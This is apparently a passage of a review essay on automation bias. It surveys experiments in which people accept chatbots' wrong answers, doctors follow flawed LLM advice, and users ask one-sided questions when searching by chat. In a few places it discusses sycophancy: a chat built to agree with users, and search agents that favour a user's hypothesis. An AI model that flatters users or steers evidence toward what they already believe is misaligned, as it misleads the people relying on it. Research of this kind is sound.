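*Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface* (Zaroukian, Bakdash and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which checking was unusually easy. In a simulated surveillance task, 161 people looked at posters around a building and used their phones to report what they saw. They had 36 questions to answer, such as which character eats pineapples. A conversational program restated each report in a simplified English that both people and computers could read, and the participant accepted or rejected this version. The program predated today's chatbots and did not use an LLM.

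The program interpreted about 92% of statements correctly, but some of its errors were obvious. When a participant reported that the zebra was in the "solver room", meaning the silver room, the program created a new room called "solver". It interpreted "Lion does not play sport" as a statement that there was a sport called "does not play".

Participants sent 2,482 reports, of which the program misread 184. They accepted 105 of the misreadings (57%), compared with 96% of the correct readings, so they must have noticed some of the errors. They could have found the rest just by comparing the program's version with what they had just written.

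Zaroukian and colleagues attribute participants' acceptance of the program's misreadings to automation bias and complacency, or to unfamiliarity with the simplified English. But many misreadings began with the participant's own spelling mistake. Someone who types "solver" and overlooks it in the program's reply may just be bad at proofreading her own text. Participants might have missed as many of these mistakes on an ordinary form. The experiment did not include one for comparison, so although it shows that people confirm a conversational program's errors, it does not show that conversation causes them to.

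The experiment did vary one feature of the interface, the progress display. Participants in "online" teams had a dashboard that showed their whole team's progress during the task, while those in "offline" teams saw only their own progress until the end. Both groups accepted about the same share of all readings, but online participants accepted 65% of misreadings, compared with 43% for offline participants. Zaroukian and colleagues suggest that the shared dashboard may have increased trust in the program or distracted people. Distraction would fit the attention account, because the dashboard gave participants something else to watch.

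However, the difference is less certain than its *p*-value of .005 suggests, because the test treated all reports as independent even though many came from the same people. Online teams also shared a database, so one participant's mistake could cause further misreadings for the others. In one team, a participant accidentally added "eats" to the database as a thing rather than an action, which affected how the program read teammates' reports.

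### Copying, scrolling and hesitating

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in how people used an LLM chatbot. They gave 77 participants three kinds of task with a chatbot based on GPT-4:

- ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert
- summarising a 700-word scientific article
- planning a trip to Copenhagen

Participants had 15 minutes for each task. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's replies, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and instructed it to defend them if anyone objected. They measured overreliance by counting how many of these errors remained in the summary or the travel plan. For the rankings, they compared each participant's performance with and without the chatbot.

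A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers divided these records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group similar stretches. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 passed tests on held-out data. Only 18 of those were clearly associated with high or low overreliance, and they yielded five patterns.

| Task | Pattern with high overreliance | Pattern with low overreliance |
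|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text |
| Summary and trip | None found | Read the task page near the start |
| Ranking | Returned to the chatbot for each item | Read its reply first, then ranked the items alone |
| Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small changes at specific places |
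| Ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | None found |

The copying patterns are the least surprising because they partly measure the same thing as the overreliance score. In the summary and trip tasks, that score is the share of planted errors that remained in the finished text, so a participant who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error and doesn't edit it raises her score.

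Reading the task page first is more informative, because it does not in itself remove any errors. Participants with low overreliance often did this within about 20 seconds of starting, and some said they had a rough idea of their answer before they used the chatbot. Having their own idea gives users something to compare the reply with. But the participants chose how to work, so people who were more careful or knew more about the subject may have been more likely to read the task first and also to catch errors.

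The last pattern, seen in nine participants, is harder to explain by a lack of attention. They paused their work on the ranking and then wrote follow-up questions. One objected, for example, that there was no air on the moon. Liu and colleagues interpret this as noticing that something may be wrong without taking effective action. The participants took their doubts back to the chatbot, which had instructions to defend the error. One of those who overrelied reported that the chatbot had convinced them in the discussion. Paying more attention to the chatbot's reply would hardly have helped the participants, since they lacked another source.

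Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-minute limit may also have encouraged rapid copying and that some participants may have lacked motivation. All participants used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether they would have copied less from an ordinary document.

Even people who open another source may end up with the wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes 30 instances in which ChatGPT users checked sources. In four of these, the user's final answer still matched ChatGPT's wrong one, while in seven the user answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong. The numbers are small, and in the four failures users may have read the source carelessly, found nothing relevant in it or misunderstood it.

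### When correcting an error takes effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links automation bias to people's preference for mental shortcuts. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct errors attributed to an AI when doing so took extra effort. The experiment's full results, published in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), make the effect look smaller and less harmful.

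Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Next to each table was a figure presented as an AI's reading of it, which the participant had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and the study used no chatbot or other AI. Half of the participants also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which were paired with wrong figures and three with right ones.

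The extra step of entering a value made participants more likely to accept figures, whether they were right or wrong. Participants who had to do this missed more errors but also marked fewer correct figures as wrong. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference in a model that accounted for other factors. Beck and colleagues describe a "weak tendency" to avoid work by reporting fewer errors.

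The extra typing also came after the judgement. Someone who spots a wrong figure but marks it as correct to avoid typing has already looked at the evidence and understood it, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey's account concerns the attention people pay before they decide. Participants may have looked less closely because they knew that finding an error would mean more work. They spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong figures and 55 seconds on tables with right ones, but these times don't show what they were looking at.

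The experiment also tested more directly whether people skip checks because they quickly learn to relax with an accurate aid. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. If this explanation were right, the first group should have missed more errors later, but there was no meaningful difference between the groups. However, three figures may be too few to form a habit.

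The researchers also offered half of the participants a chance to win a bonus for accuracy, which did not make them more accurate. A bonus should lead people to check more if they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, but this one was only £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, an average of 7.5 pence per person, so it added little incentive.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions, even though the definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. Some participants may not have read them, and others may have read them without seeing how they applied.

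With the earlier example's error rate of 20% and loss of 60 minutes per error, a check that catches 82% of errors is worth about 9.8 minutes of a user's time, and one that catches 31% is worth about 3.7. Users may therefore have good reason to check a date or a name in a chatbot's answer but not a claim they probably can't judge, even though an error in that claim may do just as much harm.

Participants with more favourable attitudes towards AI missed more errors. They had reported these attitudes at least a week before the task, so errors they found during it could not have influenced their answers. This is an advantage over Yazan and colleagues' study, which measured trust afterwards. But fewer than half of the participants had completed the earlier survey, and attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between participants could explain the result.

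### Where the evidence is still borrowed

Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that attention weakens over time depends more on older automation than the rest of their account does. To observe this weakening with a chatbot, researchers would have to follow the same users through a long run of mostly right answers and see whether they open fewer sources over time. Liu and colleagues' participants used their chatbot for about an hour, and the researchers looked for differences between people rather than a decline in each person's checking. They also did not vary whether participants had another task to attend to.

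The habit of not checking may grow more slowly with chatbots, because their accuracy varies from one subject to another. An error the user notices can draw her attention back to the evidence. But if she notices errors only in subjects she knows well, she may still stop checking in the subjects where she most needs to.

Eye tracking could help show whether people look at the evidence. Liu and colleagues' extension did not record eye movements, but they suggest doing so in future research. A source may stay open on the screen for a minute whether the user reads every line of it or looks only at the chatbot's reply beside it. Eye tracking would not show whether the user understood the source, so researchers would also have to ask questions about it, or plant a contradiction in it and see whether the user notices.

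The role of trust is uncertain. *Verification Without Distrust* reports that earlier research had not directly tested whether trust makes users check less in everyday conversations with chatbots. An experiment could test this by telling some users the chatbot's true error rate and others a rate that is too low, then counting how often each group checks the same answers.

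## How often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers

Across experiments, people accepted between about a third and about four fifths of a chatbot's wrong answers. The lower figure is for doctors who had the right answer before they saw the advice, and the higher one is for people who chose to consult a chatbot about puzzles. Because the two rates are calculated over different sets of cases, the gap is poor evidence that doctors are more careful.

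Most of these experiments compare right advice with wrong advice, or a chatbot with no chatbot. None of them gives a second group the same answers in a non-conversational form, so they don't show how much of the reliance is due to conversation.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

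In the first experiment, 359 people at a university laboratory answered seven puzzles. A control group of 121 worked alone. The other 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The control group solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

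Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer as their own without evaluating it. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator. Across the three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong accepted its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. But they recorded only participants' answers, not how participants reached them. They would also have counted someone who thought about the bat-and-ball problem, settled on 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed. The 73.2% is therefore an overreliance rate, and the share of people who stopped thinking could be much lower.

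There were probably many such cases, because the control group, which had no advice, got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Access to wrong advice lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, a drop of 14.3 points, but participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, accuracy fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points, on the puzzles where they did. So of every 100 wrong answers that participants received, they accepted about 80. About 27 of those replaced an answer that would have been right, and participants would probably have got the other 53 wrong anyway.

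By the same figures, right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3, so the two effects cancel out when the chatbot is right on 14.3 ÷ (14.3 + 25.2), or about 36%, of the puzzles. If people relied on it to the same extent, any chatbot more accurate than that would raise their average score, even one that did worse than the 46% they managed alone. This is possible because the chatbot is often wrong on puzzles they would have got wrong anyway.

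Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% in the control group), although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

### Deadlines, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as participants without a limit (72% versus 75%). The deadline mainly affected people who rejected the advice, fewer of whom found the right answer.

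In the third experiment, 450 people recruited online worked on puzzles with or without a reward for accuracy. Those in the reward group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Every participant also did one puzzle without the chatbot, which is the baseline in this table.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
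|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed wrong advice after asking for it | 80.0% | 57.7% |

Payment and feedback cut overreliance from 80% to about 58% and did not make people reject right advice more often. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces surrender without eliminating it. But the reward group was also much better at solving puzzles alone (top row). Compared with that baseline, wrong advice lowered scores by 11.7 points without rewards and 18.7 points with them. The increase could easily be due to chance, since the baseline is only one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. People who think harder are less likely to make the chatbot's mistake themselves, so they accept it less often, but they also have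 more right answers that wrong advice can change.

The experiment varied payment and feedback together, so it can't separate their effects. Feedback may well matter more, because it showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong, which users who never check a chatbot's answers rarely find out.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI changes their willingness to do so. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

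In the first experiment, half of the 314 participants could press a button that sent the question to an LLM called Step 3.5 Flash and displayed its short reply. Participants without the button declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those with it declined 6%. Because the LLM sometimes failed to reply, the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using wrong answers the LLM had produced earlier. This time, participants without the button declined 44% of the questions, and those with it declined 3%.

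In three further experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table covers the last two experiments, which had 843 and 853 participants. In the last one, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

| How the AI's answer appeared | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
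|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | $0.10 | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | $0.10 | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the conditions with no money at stake, participants correctly answered an average of 27.5% of the questions without AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

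These numbers do not measure how much harm chatbots do in everyday use. The researchers asked about details that online text rarely mentions, because LLMs tend to invent answers about them, and Step 3.5 Flash got nearly all of the questions wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they were often right, though all three failed to identify the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. If the AI had usually been right, many of the blanks would have become right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

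They argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. However, participants were not told how unreliable it was. With $0.10 to win or lose, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who has found that chatbots get most facts right could reasonably put the chance well above that, and should then answer. On this view, participants were as willing as ever to admit ignorance, but they trusted the chatbot too much on an unusual kind of question and so did not think they were ignorant.

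That mistake cost participants money. When advice was available on request, participants without AI answered 27% of questions correctly and 32% incorrectly, so they lost about half a cent per question. They had judged fairly well when to answer. Those with AI answered 16% correctly and 76% incorrectly, and lost 6 cents per question.

Participants lost about two thirds of the right answers they would have given alone. This is a more serious sign of overreliance than the fall in blank answers, because people who would have left a blank didn't know the answer anyway. The experiments involved hardly any conversation. Participants pressed a button and read one brief reply, or just found the reply on the screen, so people can abandon right answers for an AI's wrong ones without a dialogue.

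### Doctors who receive flawed advice

Professionals have more knowledge to help them judge an answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They could consult their usual resources and, if they chose, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got GPT-4o's original recommendations, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

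Assessors scored the diagnoses, the reasons for them and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

Both averages include the three cases in which the recommendations were sound. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for the overall score. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done unaided. It also had no untrained group, so although the course did not make doctors immune to errors, the trial can't rule out that it helped.

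A second trial from the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave each of 72 doctors three sound and three flawed recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a coloured rating, derived from three different LLMs, for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so doctors given flawed recommendations evidently had room to improve even with a newer chatbot. The trial does not measure how much the flawed recommendations lowered scores, because every doctor received them.

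Planted errors are likely to be more frequent than real ones, and may be easier or harder to spot. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used errors that a system made by itself. They gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an assistant's answers and could change their own. The assistant was based on Llama-4 Scout and searches medical texts, which it cites.

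With the assistant's help, participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. No group reconsidered its answers without help, so some of the gain could come from a second look. It is probably not much, because the assistant's answer was right in all 110 corrected cases.

The doctors performed about equally well on the two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. They corrected 64.3% of their wrong answers when the assistant's advice was right (relative AI reliance), and kept 64.6% of their right answers when the advice was wrong (relative self-reliance). But there were 171 cases in which only the assistant was right at first, and 48 in which only the doctor was. The doctors therefore made more than three times as many final errors through underreliance (61 wrong answers they kept when the advice was right) as through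 overreliance (17 right answers they gave up when the advice was wrong).

The doctors also rated whether each source the assistant cited supported its answer. When they thought at least one source supported a wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk of citations. But the citations may not explain the whole difference, because a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it, and the wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been more plausible. Still, the result suggests that looking at a source protects people only if they can tell whether it supports the answer.

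### When doctors gain little from good advice

Underreliance may also explain the result of an earlier trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) divided 50 doctors into a group with access to GPT-4 and a group with only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources (95% interval 2 to 30). The doctors who had GPT-4 may have rejected good suggestions or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

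Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which doctors who used GPT-4 for treatment and care decisions scored higher than those who did not, but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. When an AI is better than its users at a task, accepting its answer is often their best choice, and the difficulty is recognising when it is not.

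Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a chatbot that prepared patients' consultations had changed what doctors wrote. A classification program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so wholesale copying is unlikely. But doctors may have ignored the chatbot's material or independently agreed with it, and the study did not compare how they handled right and wrong statements.

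### Experience, reasoning and trust

The clearest figures on professional experience come from a simulated aid for reading mammograms, which was not a chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms using what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

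| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions lowered even the most experienced group's accuracy by 37 points, compared with 60 for the least experienced. The scores in the first column include any help from correct suggestions, so the radiologists might have scored lower than 80% alone, in which case the falls overstate the harm compared with having no aid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with an AI's errors more often than their seniors do.

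In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists estimated from tissue samples whether the proportion of tumour cells was above 25%. They abandoned a correct judgment for an AI's wrong one in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure. This low rate makes them look more resistant to wrong advice than they were, because it is 38 out of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The rate would be higher among cases where only the pathologist was right at first. The pathologists also corrected 29 of their own errors after correct advice, so in this task the AI's advice introduced more errors than it corrected.

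Shaw and Nave's participants who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test followed wrong advice less often. A score one standard deviation higher corresponded to about a quarter of the odds of following wrong advice. Participants who said they liked mental effort used the chatbot less, but this preference did not reliably predict whether they followed its errors once they had asked it. Experts and good reasoners probably both do better because they are more likely to have a right answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

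In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, each standard-deviation increase in trust in AI was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. But they measured trust after the puzzles, so catching the chatbot in an error may have lowered it. This probably doesn't fully explain the link, because Beck and colleagues found a similar one with attitudes measured beforehand.

### What money changes

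A small bonus did not improve accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but offering or taking away $0.10 for each answer did in Marcoccia and colleagues' work, at least for participants with AI. In the experiment that reminded participants of the payment before each question, those with AI asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. Payment did not affect the accuracy of participants without AI in that experiment, so it seems to have worked by making people less ready to use or accept the advice.

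When payment increased "I don't know" answers, it did so by similar amounts with and without AI, and the large gap between the two groups remained. This contradicted Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that an AI would weaken the effect of payment.

Shaw and Nave's rewards produced a larger gain, of about 15 points, when the advice was wrong. Their participants received feedback as well as payment, and could check a puzzle with simple arithmetic, whereas a fact such as the colour of a cartoon turtle can't be worked out. Incentives are therefore most useful when people can find the answer with more effort. When they can't, the best they can do is decline to answer or consult another source.

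The effect of high stakes is less clear. Doctors treating real patients have stronger reasons to be careful than people earning cents per question, but the doctors in these trials mostly worked on written cases, where a wrong diagnosis harmed no patients.

### When errors become rare

These experiments include far more errors than people would get from a good chatbot on ordinary questions. Half of the recommendations for Qazi and colleagues' second group were wrong, as were about half of the answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. There are two reasons to expect people to catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Checking will reveal an error less often, so people may do less of it. And the easy errors will probably disappear first, leaving those that few users could recognise. The question about the vehicle in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, which all the stronger models got wrong, may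 be typical of the questions that models will continue to get wrong.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied the error rate. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then stated the most they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them $0.50 if the tool succeeded.

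The average offer was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People were less willing to use a tool that failed more often, but the drop was small. If the tool's record were all that mattered, a 90% chance of success would be worth 45 cents and a 50% chance 25 cents, a difference of 20 cents instead of 6. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, which gave them a reason to discount the tool's record. But even someone who expected only half of her descriptions to be good enough should have lowered her offer by 10 cents.

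Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because such failures make a tool seem unpredictable. The offers were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It seems that failing at something simple does not necessarily make users more suspicious of a chatbot's other answers. But the experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people accept wrong output. Participants could also see every failure, whereas chatbot users can miss errors.

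Only one result concerns rare errors, and it also comes from an aid that was not a chatbot. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed lung tissue with and without an AI whose prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. The researchers found that adopting an error had harmed a pathologist's reading in only 12 observations, a tenth of the wrong predictions. This is much less than the radiologists' losses with an aid that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. The result suggests that experts don't always miss rare errors, but the two studies' tasks and definitions of harm differ too much to show that rarer errors are easier to catch.

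No experiment described here varies how often a chatbot is wrong and then counts how many of its errors people accept. Such an experiment would need to mix the same wrong answers with different numbers of right ones, so that if people caught fewer errors, it could not be because the errors were harder to spot. It would also need many questions per person, because at an error rate of 2%, someone who answers 50 questions sees only one error.

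Even without that experiment, one can put a limit on the damage. If users already accept 80% of a chatbot's errors, that rate can rise by at most a quarter, to 100%. If the chatbot then improved from 20 errors per 100 answers to 5, its users would go from accepting 16 wrong answers to accepting no more than 5, even if they stopped checking altogether. They could still end up worse off if the remaining errors did more harm, for example because people had begun to use the chatbot for decisions they would once have taken to a doctor or a lawyer.

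## Fewer questions, sources and alternatives

An error in a chatbot's answer does less harm if the user keeps looking, which depends partly on how the search proceeds. For example, a man with a sore knee assumes he has runner's knee and asks a chatbot how to treat it. The chatbot gives him one set of exercises, whereas a search engine would have listed several pages, perhaps including one about arthritis. He then asks how often to do the exercises, so his second question builds on the first reply. He stops looking once he has a plan that seems good enough.

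Only follow-up questions require a conversation. People also type their assumptions into search engines and stop at the first adequate result, and most search engines now place an AI summary above the links. A difference between using a chatbot and using a search engine may therefore have little to do with the conversation.

A list of search results shows who published each page. *In Search of Better Search*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that users who get an AI summary instead may not know what is missing.

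### One-sided questions

People tend to seek information that agrees with what they already believe, which psychologists call selective exposure. Sharma, Liao and Xiao tested whether searching by chat strengthens this tendency in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024). They asked 115 American adults for their views on one of three topics: universal health care, student debt relief, or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants then searched for information, entering at least three queries, and wrote a short essay.

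One group used a search engine that listed articles by title and opening lines. Another used a chat in which GPT-4 summarised the relevant passages. A third used the same chat with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to stay neutral. Coders who did not know which system a participant had used then classified all 391 queries, which gave each participant a score:

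Confirmatory querying = (queries that favour the user's view − queries that favour the opposite view) ÷ all queries

Someone who supports funding for sanctuary cities and asks three questions about its benefits and two about its drawbacks scores (3 − 2) ÷ 5, or 20%. A person who asks only neutral questions scores 0%.

After the search, participants rated two new articles from 1 to 5, one that agreed with their original view and one that opposed it. The last two columns show how much higher they rated the article that agreed with them.

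| System | Participants | Queries per person | Confirmatory querying | Gap in agreement | Gap in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 40 | 3.15 | 1.46% | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Chat | 38 | 3.53 | 15.00% | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Chat with references | 37 | 3.54 | 16.15% | 1.89 | 0.89 |

Both chat groups asked significantly more one-sided questions than the search engine group, and the references made no difference. With about 3.5 queries per person, a score of 15% means each chat user asked roughly half a question more for their own side than for the other. Most questions took no side. The paper reports that 20.16% of participants' queries favoured their own view and 5.16% the opposite one. It presents these as averages for all participants, but the 15-point difference between them matches only the score of the group that used chat without references.

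Chat users asked slightly more questions than search engine users, though the required minimum of three left little room for a difference. But search engine users opened an average of 7.8 articles that took a side, while participants who had references in the chat clicked on fewer than one per session. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the narrowing in sources, because each chat reply could combine several documents.

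Search engine users were also selective, but in the articles they opened rather than the queries they typed. Of the opened articles that took a side, 58% agreed with the user. Of the time chat users spent reading replies that took a side, about 60% went to replies that agreed with them. The two measures are not equivalent, but they suggest that people are about as selective with a search engine as with a chat. The score for confirmatory querying doesn't count clicks, so it makes search engine users look more even-handed than they were.

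It is also unclear how far the one-sided questions affected people's opinions. Participants' own attitudes hardly changed in any group, and their essays leaned towards their original view equally across groups. The groups' opinions differed only in the gaps between their ratings of the two new articles, and only for agreement and trust, not for how extreme the articles seemed. Sharma and colleagues interpret the wider gaps as polarisation. The study had about 40 people per group and six hypotheses, so the result needs repeating.

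The researchers suggest that people express opinions in a chat because it resembles a social exchange. One participant called American colleges "disgusting overpriced and greedy" while asking about debt relief. A simpler explanation is that people have learned to give search engines keywords and give chatbots whole sentences. It's hard to write two sentences about student loan forgiveness without revealing an opinion, whereas the keywords "student loan forgiveness" reveal none. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give people a search engine that accepts full sentences but does not converse.

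### A chatbot that takes the user's side

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 new participants a chat biased towards or against their stated view. The biased chats drew only on documents that were neutral or supported the chosen side, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to favour that side. They compared these participants with the 75 chat users from the first experiment, who had used a neutral system. This makes 223 people, although the paper's introduction gives 213.

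Confirmatory querying was 42.92% with the agreeable chat, 15.57% with the neutral one and 12.33% with the opposing one. The comparison between the agreeable and opposing chats is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to those two, whereas the neutral group came from an earlier round of recruitment. Participants wrote their first question before seeing any reply, so this large difference must have come mainly from later questions. For example, one participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. An agreeable reply seems to prompt another question in the same direction.

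Users of the agreeable chat barely noticed its bias. Their ratings of its bias did not differ significantly from the neutral group's ratings, while users of the opposing chat recognised that it was biased against their views. The opposing chat did not lead people to ask more balanced questions. Its users wrote less one-sided essays than users of the agreeable chat, but they may just have written up the material they had received.

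A sycophantic model could produce the agreeable condition without anyone designing it, because it would endorse each user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues deliberately created a strong bias, however, so their figure of 43% is not an estimate for ordinary chatbots.

Today's chatbots also run their own searches, and these can narrow too. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave models a hypothesis before they searched a collection with balanced evidence for a right and a wrong answer. A wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models. With Qwen3-Next, relevant sources appeared in the search results only 9.5 points less often, but the model opened them 32.5 points less often. When the hypothesis came from the user, the cause might have been confirmation bias, trust in the user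 or sycophancy. No people took part, but the result suggests that a user's assumption can affect which pages the chatbot reads as well as which questions the user asks.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compares four major platforms and finds that they also differ in when they search and which websites they tend to use, so a person who asks the same question on two platforms may receive answers from different parts of the web. Some claims in the platforms' replies had no support in the search results the researchers could observe. Sharma and colleagues fixed the documents in advance, which made their comparison cleaner but excluded any narrowing caused by a platform's choice of sources.

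### How wording selects the answer

The most extensive evidence on assumptions in search terms is about search engines. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total. In one, 768 people stated their beliefs on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine, and wrote the search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way, as "caffeine health risks" does. The terms tended to lean toward what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak (.13 to .24).

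The effect was somewhat stronger when 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about (a correlation of .34). Only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed. So people can narrow a search without meaning to, although some may not have wanted to admit that motive.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording affects beliefs by randomly assigning people opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Participants ran the search on Google and then gave their opinion. In a later study, 774 people instead read replies that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had produced for the same terms. The table shows the gap between the two groups' opinions afterwards, in standard deviations, for three of the topics.

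| Topic | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
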